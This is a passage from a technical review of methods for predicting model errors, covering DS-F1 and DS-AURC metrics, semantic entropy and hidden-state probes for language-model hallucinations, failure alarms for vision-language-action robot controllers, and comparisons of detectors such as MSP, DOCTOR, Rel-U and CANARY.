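The F1 score is 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall), and DS-F1 is the highest F1 score that any pair of thresholds achieves. Suppose a test has 100 in-distribution and 100 OOD images, and the system accepts 70 correct answers, 5 wrong answers to in-distribution images and 15 OOD images. Precision is 70/90, recall is 70/100 and the F1 score is 73.7%. With twice as many OOD images of the same kind, the system would accept 30 of them and the score would fall to 68.3%, so the score depends on the proportion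 of OOD images in the test.

The second metric, DS-AURC, extends the risk–coverage curve. Coverage is the share of in-distribution inputs accepted, and risk is the share of accepted answers that are either wrong or given for OOD inputs. Several pairs of thresholds can produce the same coverage, and the metric uses the pair with the lowest risk.

Li and colleagues used the MSP as the confidence score and tried many OOD scores beside it. The table compares the MSP alone with the best pair for each test, in per cent. "Near" OOD images resemble the training classes more than "far" ones do:

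| Metric and training data | Near OOD | Far OOD |
|---|---|---|
| F1, CIFAR-100 (higher is better) | 67.4 → 67.7 | 57.0 → 59.2 |
| F1, ImageNet (higher is better) | 70.6 → 70.7 | 79.1 → 79.6 |
| AURC, CIFAR-100 (lower is better) | 20.3 → 19.6 | 36.8 → 31.3 |
| AURC, ImageNet (lower is better) | 24.1 → 22.6 | 9.8 → 7.7 |

Two scores can never do worse than one by these metrics, because setting one threshold low enough to accept every input leaves a single-score detector. The size of the gain is more informative. The second score helps least on near OOD images, where the gain is small and an unfamiliar object is most likely to be mistaken for a familiar one.

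Li and colleagues also propose a training recipe, SURE+, which blends and distorts training images, favours solutions whose loss changes little when the weights are slightly altered, and keeps a running average of the weights. On CIFAR-100, it raised accuracy from 77.3% to 81.7%. With the MSP as the only score, DS-F1 rose from 67.4% to 70.7% for near OOD images and from 57.0% to 61.4% for far ones. Higher accuracy explains part of this rise, since recall counts only correct answers, but not all of it. The earlier recipe SURE raised accuracy to 80.6% but lowered DS-F1 for far OOD images to 53.1%.

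DS-F1 uses thresholds chosen on the test data, which isn't possible in deployment. In a more realistic experiment, Li and colleagues chose the thresholds with CIFAR-10 as the OOD data and then tested on handwritten digits. The pair of scores reached an F1 of 26.0%, about one point higher than the OOD score alone (24.9%) and slightly further above the MSP (24.4%). With the best thresholds for the digits, the pair would have reached 31.9%, so choosing them on CIFAR-10 lowered the F1 by about six points.

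## Predicting the errors of language models and robot controllers

A classifier's soft prediction gives a probability for every possible answer. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and its softmax layer gives probabilities only for the next token. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. This product shrinks as the answer gets longer, and probability is also split among wordings with the same meaning. For example, a model that is confident about the capital of France may still divide its probability between "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital is Paris". A robot controller produces a sequence of movements, and an early error can ruin the rest, so an alarm is most useful before the failure happens.

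### Entropy over meanings

*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) measures how much a model's answers to the same question differ in meaning.

1. Sample several answers to the question. The main experiments use ten.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each entails the other in the context of the question. A second language model judges the entailment.
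3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group, rescale the totals to sum to one, and compute their entropy.

A discrete version replaces the probabilities with each group's share of the samples, so it also works when a service returns only text. Suppose seven of ten answers name Paris, two name Lyon and one names Marseille. The semantic entropy is

−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 nats,

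where a nat is the unit of entropy for natural logarithms. Ten answers with the same meaning give 0, and ten with different meanings give 2.30. An entropy over exact wordings would also be 2.30 for ten differently worded answers that all named Paris. The three shares work like a soft prediction, so one could equally compute an MSP of 0.7 or a Gini score of 0.46 from them.

The result depends on how the method groups answers by meaning. In one example, some answers dated the launch of a television service to 1998 and others to 1 October 1998. The method treated these as different meanings and wrongly flagged a correct answer.

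Farquhar and colleagues tested six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on five sets of questions, including trivia, biology and arithmetic. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 79.0% for detecting wrong answers, compared with 69.1% for an entropy that ignores meaning. P(True), the probability the model gives to "true" when asked whether its own answer is true, had an average of 69.8%. For longer texts, the researchers split biographies into single claims, generated questions that each claim would answer, and measured the entropy of new answers to those questions.

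### The same wrong answer every time

If all ten samples wrongly name Sydney as the capital of Australia, the semantic entropy is zero. Farquhar and colleagues therefore limit their claim to wrong answers that vary between samples, and exclude errors a model has learned from its training data. Kalita and Singh found a similar weakness in image classifiers, whose wrong labels often stayed the same after small changes to the image.

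Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call an error self-consistent if 15 samples and the model's most likely answer all have the same wrong meaning. They tested detectors on these errors and on inconsistent ones separately. The table gives AUROCs in per cent, averaged over four models and two sets of questions:

| Detector | Self-consistent errors | Inconsistent errors |
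|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 56.3 | 75.4 |
| P(True) | 66.4 | 78.8 |
| Semantic entropy | 46.3 | 88.2 |
| Probe on the model's hidden states | 74.9 | 88.6 |
| The same, plus a probe on a second model | 82.8 | 92.2 |

Semantic entropy is almost the best at detecting inconsistent errors but the worst at detecting self-consistent ones. Its low AUROC on the latter follows largely from how self-consistent errors are defined. If the detector used the same samples that defined the errors, every self-consistent error would get the lowest possible score, so the AUROC couldn't exceed 50%.

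Self-consistent errors also become a larger share of all errors as models grow. Among Qwen models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and Llama models with 1 to 70 billion, the larger ones made far fewer inconsistent errors but about the same number of self-consistent errors, or slightly more.

The probes in the table are small networks that Tan and colleagues trained on one set of questions and tested on the other. A second model helps because different models tend to make different self-consistent errors. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. In one test with a 72-billion-parameter second model, the best combination gave no weight to the first model's probe, so the improvement may come partly from the second model's greater knowledge.

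*The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Semantic entropy had AUROCs of 55% to 60% on four models, while probes on the hidden states reached 80% to 94%. The test is unusually hard for semantic entropy because it pairs a correct answer with an incorrect one for each question. In its original form, semantic entropy gives one score per question, so it can't tell the two answers apart.

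The probes' advantage was limited to such misconceptions. On three ordinary question sets, P(True) reached 93% to 95% with Qwen2-7B, about the same as a detector based on hidden states. Probes trained only on TruthfulQA also transferred badly, with average AUROCs of 39% to 66% on other question sets. Training on several sets raised the averages to between 73% and 91% for instruction-tuned models.

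### Semantic entropy in later comparisons

Semantic entropy has had moderate scores in later tests. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) retested it on the original five question sets with Falcon-7B and obtained AUROCs from 66.5% to 83.1%, averaging 74%. The discrete version's AUROC was within 1.3 points of the full version's on every set. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) compared 16 methods on three models. Semantic entropy scored 77% to 81% in the basic setting and 71% to 79% in harder settings with further sources of uncertainty, and it was the best method in some of the harder settings.

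*The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang et al., 2026) tested 21 methods and ranked Deg and EigV first, which both use a graph to measure agreement among sampled answers. On trivia questions with Qwen3-1.7B, however, each had an AUROC of 69.9%, the same as semantic entropy. They did much better than semantic entropy on calibration, which also counts towards the overall ranking.

On school mathematics without written reasoning, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 45.9% with the same model. The AURC was about 98%, so nearly every answer was wrong and the AUROC depends on very few correct ones. Most models in these comparisons are small by 2026 standards, so the figures may not carry over to the strongest models.

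### Predicting mistakes from the prompt alone

Sampling ten answers takes about ten times as much computation as writing one. Mi, Villavicencio and Moosavi (2025), in *From Input Perception to Predictive Insight*, try to predict a mistake before the model has written anything. Like the direct error models for regression, their method trains a second model on past errors, but its inputs describe how predictable the language model finds the prompt. It uses four measures for each token:

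- Surprisal is −log₂ of the token's probability given the preceding text. A token with a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits.
- Entropy is computed over the model's probabilities for the next token.
- Confidence-weighted surprisal adds a penalty when the model's prediction is far from a sharply peaked one.
- Contextual influence measures how much a token helps predict the next one. If it raises the next token's probability from 0.1 to 0.4, the score is 2 bits.

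The basic version takes the average and maximum of each measure over the sentence. A second version adds features of the phrase likely to cause an error, such as an idiom. The datasets mark where this phrase is. A logistic regression or a small neural network then predicts whether the answer will be wrong.

Mi and colleagues tested seven Llama and Qwen models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on five datasets of figurative language. DICE contains idioms, MOH-X and TroFi contain metaphors, and PUB 14 and ConMeC contain metonymy, such as using "glass" to mean the wine in it. Most questions ask whether an expression is literal or figurative.

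The baselines use the same two kinds of classifier but only one feature: the average log-probability of the tokens, the average of the highest next-token probabilities, or a measure of how odd the strangest token is. For Qwen2.5-14B, all three had an F1 score of zero on four of the five datasets. The table shows the F1 for that model with the neural network, in per cent. The last column, calculated from the model's accuracy, shows the score for flagging every answer:

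| Dataset | Wrong answers | Baselines | Sentence features | With phrase features | Flag everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICE | 16.3 | 0 | 5.7 | 27.6 | 28.0 |
| MOH-X | 13.9 | 0 | 9.5 | 11.8 | 24.4 |
| TroFi | 33.1 | 0 | 26.1 | 35.2 | 49.7 |
| ConMeC | 37.7 | 0 | 33.5 | 40.4 | 54.8 |
| PUB 14 | 78.6 | 87.8 | 88.3 | 84.2 | 88.0 |

An F1 of zero means only that the classifier flagged no actual error at its threshold, so the zeros don't establish the lack of signal that Mi and colleagues infer from them. A classifier with a weak feature tends to predict the more common outcome every time. It flags nothing and scores zero if most answers are right, but if most are wrong, it flags everything and its F1 is 2e/(1 + e), where e is the error rate. Llama-3.2-1B was wrong on 97.8% of ConMeC, which gives an F1 of 98.9%, exactly the score of all three baselines.

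The new features change which answers the classifier flags, but for this model they never clearly beat flagging everything. The evidence is better for Llama-3.2-3B on idioms. Flagging everything would score 61%, while logistic regression scores 75% with the log-probability baseline and 80% with the phrase features. An AUROC would show more directly how well the features rank the answers. A deployed system would also have to find the difficult phrases itself.

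### Alarms before a robot fails

Vision-language-action models take camera images and a written instruction and output short sequences of robot movements. A monitor checks such a model many times during each attempt at a task, so a small false-alarm rate per check can become a large one per attempt. If each of 50 checks had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, 39% of successful attempts would have at least one. The alarm threshold therefore has to limit the false-alarm rate per attempt rather than per check.

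*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents VLA-TuG, a probe that reads the controller's hidden states at every step. A recurrent network, which keeps a memory of earlier steps, turns these states into a failure score. VLA-TuG raises an alarm the first time the score reaches a threshold. The probe adds 0.12 milliseconds to a 54-millisecond controller call.

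A language model that can process video marked the moment when each failed attempt in the training data went wrong. During training, the probe learns to give high scores to all steps up to that moment and ignores later steps, which Podolinsky and colleagues reason would teach it to recognise failures that have already happened. In simulations with the LIBERO-X benchmark, other ways of labelling the steps reduced early detection by 24% to 50% on average.

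The main measure plots the share of failures that the probe catches in time against the share of successful attempts with a false alarm. It averages the first share over false-alarm rates from 0% to 40%, so random alarms would score about 20% or less. The table compares three detectors on tasks absent from their training. SAFE-LSTM is an earlier probe that treats every step of a failed attempt as a failure, and the distance detector compares each step with past successes and failures by Mahalanobis distance. GR00T and π0.5 are two controllers:

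| Unseen tasks | Distance | SAFE-LSTM | VLA-TuG |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-10, π0.5 | 40.2 | 34.9 | 47.9 |
| LIBERO-10, GR00T | 29.2 | 51.2 | 47.4 |
| LIBERO-X, new tasks | 30.6 | 40.4 | 40.2 |
| LIBERO-X, new combinations of familiar elements | 22.3 | 41.2 | 47.0 |
| LIBERO-X, new skills | 15.9 | 30.1 | 39.0 |
| Real robot arm | 19.6 | 25.1 | 25.8 |

VLA-TuG has the largest lead on new skills. On new attempts at familiar tasks in that setting, the distance detector did best, with 71.2%, but it fell to 15.9% on new skills. On the real robot, no detector did much better than random alarms, and moving the marked failure times one second later put SAFE-LSTM ahead.

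### Bounding missed failures and false alarms together

Earlier monitors for these controllers limited only the false-alarm rate. Podolinsky and colleagues choose a threshold that also guarantees a minimum share of failures caught in time. For each of 181 candidate thresholds, they count the false alarms and the missed or late alarms in a separate set of labelled attempts. A threshold passes only if exact binomial tests, corrected for testing many thresholds, support both targets. With probability at least 90% over the choice of labelled attempts, every threshold that passes meets both targets. If none passes, the method returns no threshold.

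The tests are strict enough that, with 80 successful attempts and a false-alarm limit of 20%, a threshold can pass only if it produces at most six false alarms (7.5%).

Podolinsky and colleagues ran the method 14 times on LIBERO-X. With a false-alarm limit of 20% and a target of catching 35% of failures in time, it found a threshold in seven runs. On new attempts at familiar tasks, all seven thresholds met both requirements. A conformal method, which controls only false alarms, returned a threshold in all 14 runs but stayed within the limit in 57% of them. This is consistent with its guarantee, which holds only on average over calibration sets. With a false-alarm limit of 10%, no early-detection target passed in even half of the runs.

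The guarantee assumes that new attempts are exchangeable with the labelled ones, an assumption that fails when the task is new. On unseen tasks, the seven thresholds kept false alarms within the limit in 71% of runs and met the early-detection target in 57%. Some runs share unseen tasks, so these percentages are rough. The bounds also assume that the marked failure times are correct. On the real robot, each calibration set contained only 12 to 14 successful attempts, too few to support useful targets.

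The two targets can also be used in the base-rate formula to calculate a lower bound on the share of alarms that are real. Here the bound is 71%, but only because the controller failed in about 58% of attempts. If it had failed in 5% of attempts, the same targets would guarantee only 8%.

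## How the detectors compare

The choice of detector depends partly on the user's access to the model, the amount of labelled data and the time allowed for each prediction. The table covers the main detectors, including the plug-in and error-diversity detectors (DV-Y and DV-D) for regression.

| Detector | What it estimates | Access to the model | Labelled data | Trained parts | Cost per input | Guarantee |
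|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN | How familiar the input is | Logits and gradients | Sample OOD images for tuning | None, but two settings need tuning | Two forward passes and one backward | None |
| DOCTOR | Chance of a wrong answer | Probabilities, plus gradients for the optional step | None for the basic score | None | One forward pass, or as ODIN with the step | Bounds on the chance of error, usually too wide to use |
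| Rel-U | Spread over classes that the model confuses | As DOCTOR | Hundreds to thousands of examples, including errors | One weight per pair of classes | As DOCTOR | None |
| Plug-in | Chance of an error above ε | Predictions | Inputs with true values | A distribution estimator | One run of the estimator | Optimal if the estimated distribution is exact |
| DV-Y, DV-D | A score from pairs of likely errors | Predictions | As plug-in | The same estimator and a function h | Thousands of runs of h | None for the learned h |
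| Group-wise | Error rate among similar predictions | Probabilities | Held-out examples marked right or wrong | A mixture of Gaussians | One forward pass | An interval for the group's error rate |
| CANARY | MSP combined with distance from the predicted class | Internal features | Training set and clean validation set | Principal components and one weight | One forward pass and a neighbour search | None |

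The column for labelled data leaves out the labels needed to set a threshold. Granese and colleagues call setting the threshold the most important obstacle to using DOCTOR, because it takes validation examples that can be too expensive to collect. Suppose a user wants to be 95% sure of catching at least 95% of a classifier's errors. If the user collects n errors and sets the threshold just low enough to flag all of them, the chance that it catches less than 95% of future errors is 0.95ⁿ, which falls below 5% at n = 59. If the classifier is wrong 5% of the time, the user has to label about 1,180 predictions to find 59 errors. Setting a threshold that accepts at least 95% of correct answers, with the same confidence, takes 59 correct answers, or about 62 labels.

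DV-Y and DV-D do by far the most computing per input relative to the size of the model. Their function h is a network with about 12,500 weights. Even if the 20,000 random draws make only 10,000 pairs, scoring each pair in both orders takes about 250 million multiplications. The regression models in the same experiments have around 9,000 weights, so the detector does tens of thousands of times as much arithmetic as the model it checks. With quantile regression, Altieri and colleagues' runs took roughly 4 milliseconds per training example on a V100 graphics processor, including the training update. Since h has only two inputs, a user could avoid most of this work by computing h once on a fine grid and looking up the values.

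Shin and Kim describe CANARY as never worse than the MSP, but they mean this as an observation that holds within random variation, not a proven guarantee. In their additional tests, its AUROC fell below the MSP's on 14 of 75 sets of damaged CIFAR-100 images with a Wide ResNet, and on 11 of 77 sets of shifted ImageNet images with the large transformer ViT-L/16. The largest drop was 0.05 percentage points.

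### One formula behind three detectors

DOCTOR's Gini score, Rel-U and the error-diversity detectors all have the form

s(x) = E[h(A, B) | x],

where A and B are independent draws from a distribution estimated for the input x, and h compares them. The detectors differ in what they draw and in whether h is fixed or learned:

| | Fixed h | Learned h |
|---|---|---|
| Two labels from the soft prediction | DOCTOR: 1 if the labels differ, otherwise 0 | Rel-U: a weight for each pair of classes |
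| Two errors from an estimated distribution | Plug-in: 1 if both errors exceed ε, otherwise 0 | DV-Y and DV-D: a small neural network |

The plug-in detector belongs in the table because this fixed h gives the same ranking as the estimated chance of a large error.

With λ = 0.5, Rel-U has the same training objective as DV, but they learn different kinds of function because they limit h differently. Rel-U limits the squared weights, which makes each weight proportional to the difference between wrong and right answers. DV limits only the size of each value, so every pair that is more common among bad predictions gets the full value of 1, even if the difference is small.

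In the earlier example with cats, dogs and ships, the differences for the three pairs were 0.050, 0.005 and 0.005, and Rel-U turned them into weights of 1, 0.1 and 0.1. Under DV's limit, all three weights would be 1, which gives DOCTOR's Gini score. Rel-U's advantage over DOCTOR in this example therefore depends on the limit on the weights as well as on the labelled errors.

The two rows of the table also differ in how they use the model's prediction. DOCTOR and Rel-U compare two possible labels with each other, without checking either against the prediction. The error-based detectors first measure how far each draw is from the prediction, and only then make comparisons.

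### With softmax probabilities, the plug-in detector is the MSP

An error-distribution detector can also handle classification if the discrepancy is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. Let ŷ be the classifier's answer, and suppose the label Y follows the soft prediction p. For any tolerance ε from 0 up to but not including 1, the estimated chance of a discrepancy above ε is

P(Y ≠ ŷ | x) = 1 − p(ŷ) = 1 − MSP.

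The plug-in detector therefore ranks inputs exactly as the MSP does. This is also the estimate that Granese and colleagues use in D_β.

Learning h doesn't help much. With m for the MSP, each draw is 0 with probability m and 1 with probability 1 − m, so the score is

H = h(0,0) · m² + 2 · h(0,1) · m(1 − m) + h(1,1) · (1 − m)².

H depends only on m, whatever values h takes. If the three values of h don't decrease from h(0,0) to h(1,1) and aren't all equal, H gives the same ranking as the MSP.

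DV's training would normally produce this case. The pair (0,0) should be more common for correct answers, and pairs with at least one 1 should be more common for wrong answers. Training then sets h to 0 for (0,0) and to 1 for the other pairs, which gives H = 1 − m². The soft predictions (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) therefore both score 0.64. DOCTOR rates the second as riskier, while Rel-U with the weights above rates the first as riskier.

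To improve on the MSP, this kind of detector needs a distribution from a source other than the classifier's softmax layer. A second classifier could supply another estimate of the label probabilities. More directly, a model can learn from observed errors how often the classifier is wrong on inputs like x. Given that estimate, pairs again add almost nothing, because a right-or-wrong outcome has only one probability to estimate.

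Two detectors from earlier comparisons are already error-based plug-in detectors. Sammut's method uses a very coarse estimator, replacing the softmax estimate with the observed error rate of a group. The small network in *A Data-Driven Measure of Relative Uncertainty for Misclassification Detection* is a more flexible estimator that learns from the classifier's features and its right and wrong answers. The network did worse than Rel-U on all four classifiers, which suggests that observed errors help only if the estimator suits the number of errors available. Granese and colleagues doubted that there would be enough errors, because a well-trained classifier makes few.

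The equivalence with the MSP also depends on treating all mistakes alike. Suppose a classifier labels two spots on the skin "freckle". It gives the first spot probabilities of 0.60 for freckle, 0.38 for mole and 0.02 for melanoma, and the second 0.70 for freckle and 0.30 for melanoma. The first answer is riskier according to the MSP. If the discrepancy is 1 for missing a mole and 10 for missing a melanoma, and the tolerance is 5, the plug-in detector estimates a 2% chance of a serious error for the first spot and 30% for the second. Its advantage over the MSP here comes from specifying which mistakes matter, and requires no observed errors.

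### Why the published figures do not line up

Three papers report a false positive or false rejection rate for the MSP on a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10. The rates are 34.7%, 18.2% and 32.7%, and each has a different meaning. The last column of the table gives the data on which each paper tuned its own detector:

| Paper | Rate for the MSP | Cases counted | Threshold | Tuning data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
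| Liang and colleagues | 34.7% | OOD images accepted | Accepts 95% of in-distribution images | 1,000 images from the same OOD set |
| Granese and colleagues | 18.2% | Correct answers rejected | Rejects 95% of wrong answers | The test sets |
| Dadalto and colleagues | 32.7% | Wrong answers accepted | Accepts 95% of correct answers | A separate part of the test set |
| Altieri and colleagues | Does not apply | Good predictions flagged | Flags 90% of bad predictions | A validation set with 20% of the data |

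The first rate concerns images of unknown things, while the third concerns mistakes on ordinary images, although the two rates look similar. The second rate also concerns mistakes, but it and the third describe opposite ends of the trade-off between missed errors and false alarms.

An invented example shows how much the definition matters. Two detectors give higher scores to riskier answers. For both, the scores of correct answers follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Detector 1 gives wrong answers a mean score of 2 with a standard deviation of 0.7, and detector 2 gives them a mean of 3 with a standard deviation of 1.5. The rates are then:

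| Measure | Detector 1 | Detector 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers rejected, catching 95% of errors | 19.8% | 29.7% |
| Correct answers rejected, catching 90% of errors | 13.5% | 14.1% |
| Wrong answers accepted, accepting 95% of correct answers | 30.6% | 18.3% |
| AUROC | 94.9% | 95.2% |

Detector 1 is clearly better by the measure Granese and colleagues use, while detector 2 is clearly better by the one Dadalto and colleagues use. The two are almost level at the 90% setting that Altieri and colleagues use. Detector 2 gives many errors very high scores but gives a few errors scores similar to those of correct answers. Those few determine how many correct answers it must reject to catch 95% of the errors.

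The rates for detector 1 are also close to the 18.2% and 32.7% published for the MSP. The two papers used different networks, but the same detector could have produced both sets of rates.

The AUROC avoids this problem because it stays the same if the two classes swap roles and the score changes sign. It still depends on the task, so an AUROC of 98% for separating CIFAR-10 images from photographs of scenes can't be compared with one of 94% for separating right from wrong answers. In regression, each tolerance also defines a separate task.

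The tuning data also give some detectors information that others lack, so the most useful comparisons test several detectors on the same classifier with the same tuning data. Dadalto and colleagues did this for the MSP, ODIN, DOCTOR and Rel-U. Sammut compared ODIN, DOCTOR and Rel-U with the group-wise method but didn't describe the tuning. Their results differ on whether Rel-U beats DOCTOR on CIFAR-10. Shin and Kim compared CANARY with 19 other detectors, including DOCTOR and the MSP, but not with ODIN, Rel-U or the group-wise method.

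### A fair test of both kinds of detector

None of these six papers tests ODIN, DOCTOR, Rel-U or CANARY against DV-Y and DV-D, the error-distribution detectors of Altieri and colleagues. Their paper evaluates DV-Y and DV-D only on regression, against plug-in detectors. The classifier detectors need a soft prediction, which an ordinary regression model doesn't have.

Dividing a numerical target into bands would allow a direct test of the detectors. For example, house prices could be divided into ten $50,000 bands. A classifier would predict the band, and the midpoint of that band would serve as the numerical prediction. All detectors would then evaluate the same prediction from the same frozen model.

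If the tolerance is half a band, $25,000, a true price is within tolerance of the chosen band's midpoint exactly when it lies in that band, apart from prices on the boundary. MSP, ODIN, DOCTOR, Rel-U, the group-wise method and CANARY could then be used to detect wrong bands, and the plug-in and DV detectors to detect errors above $25,000, and both groups would have the same cases to detect.

Each detector should get the same labelled examples, separate from the classifier's training data and the final test data. Detectors without learned parts could use these examples to choose a temperature. The error-based estimators should learn from errors on these examples rather than on the training data. The larger datasets of Altieri and colleagues, such as the power plant data with 9,568 examples, would suit the test better than the small Boston data.

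At this tolerance, a plug-in detector that uses the softmax probabilities must have exactly the same AUROC as the MSP, so any difference would indicate a fault in the evaluation. The difference between D_β and the MSP in the paper on DOCTOR indicates such a fault.

Comparing the MSP with an error-based plug-in detector would measure the value of observed errors. Comparing that plug-in detector with DV-D would measure the value of learning h for errors, and comparing DOCTOR with Rel-U would measure the value of learning h for labels.

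A second round could use a tolerance of one and a half bands, or $75,000, so that only misses by two or more bands count as errors. The softmax plug-in score would then be one minus the combined probability of the chosen band and its neighbours, which is no longer the MSP. This round would show whether detectors designed for the size of an error have an advantage when size matters. Papers should report both kinds of operating point and the difference between detectors on each random split.

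### Which detector suits which situation

If only the class probabilities are available, the MSP is the sensible default for finding mistakes. The Gini score has rarely improved on it without the gradient step. With a few thousand labelled examples, the user can tune the temperature. The user can also apply ODIN's high temperature, but not its change to the input.

The input steps require access to gradients. DOCTOR's step is worth testing for detecting mistakes, since it lowered the false rejection rate on all four image datasets in the original experiments. ODIN remains an option for detecting unfamiliar images with small convolutional networks, but it did worse than the MSP on transformers. One setting can't serve both purposes well, because the two steps push the network's confidence in opposite directions. Computing both scores takes three forward and two backward passes if the scores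 share the first forward pass.

The best first use of labelled errors is to set the temperature and the threshold. Rel-U becomes attractive if the classifier has few classes, confuses particular pairs of them and makes enough errors to learn from. It is worth comparing with the temperature-scaled MSP on examples that neither method has used. The group-wise method suits someone who must report an error rate with a margin of error, for instance to a regulator, and can accept a figure for a group instead of a single case.

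For numerical predictions, a plug-in detector is the simplest starting point, preferably with errors from held-out data or cross-fitting. It is better to try several estimators before trying DV, which is most promising with quantile regression. DV is a poor fit if the tolerance changes often, because each change requires retraining h.

CANARY is a cautious addition to the MSP for a classifier that will be used on changed versions of familiar things, such as new camera angles or drawings of known objects. It doesn't suit a model whose training data is unavailable. Shin and Kim tested CANARY on ObjectNet, a set of photographs taken to vary the background, rotation and viewpoint of everyday objects. The benefit again depended on how well the MSP ranks clean images. Of their two ViT-B/16 versions, the one with the weaker MSP gained 1.04 points and the other gained almost nothing.

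On damaged CIFAR-100 images, CANARY raised the average AUROC of a ResNet-18 from 79.2% to 79.6%, but fDBD reached 80.1%. A user who can test on realistic shifted images might therefore prefer fDBD. Without such images, CANARY is safer, because fDBD fell well below the MSP on some ImageNet networks.

Inputs from entirely new classes call for a separate OOD score with its own threshold. The group-wise intervals are no longer valid under any of these changes unless the user can correct for the shift. For regression, a user who expects new kinds of input should at least add a check of how far each input is from the training examples.
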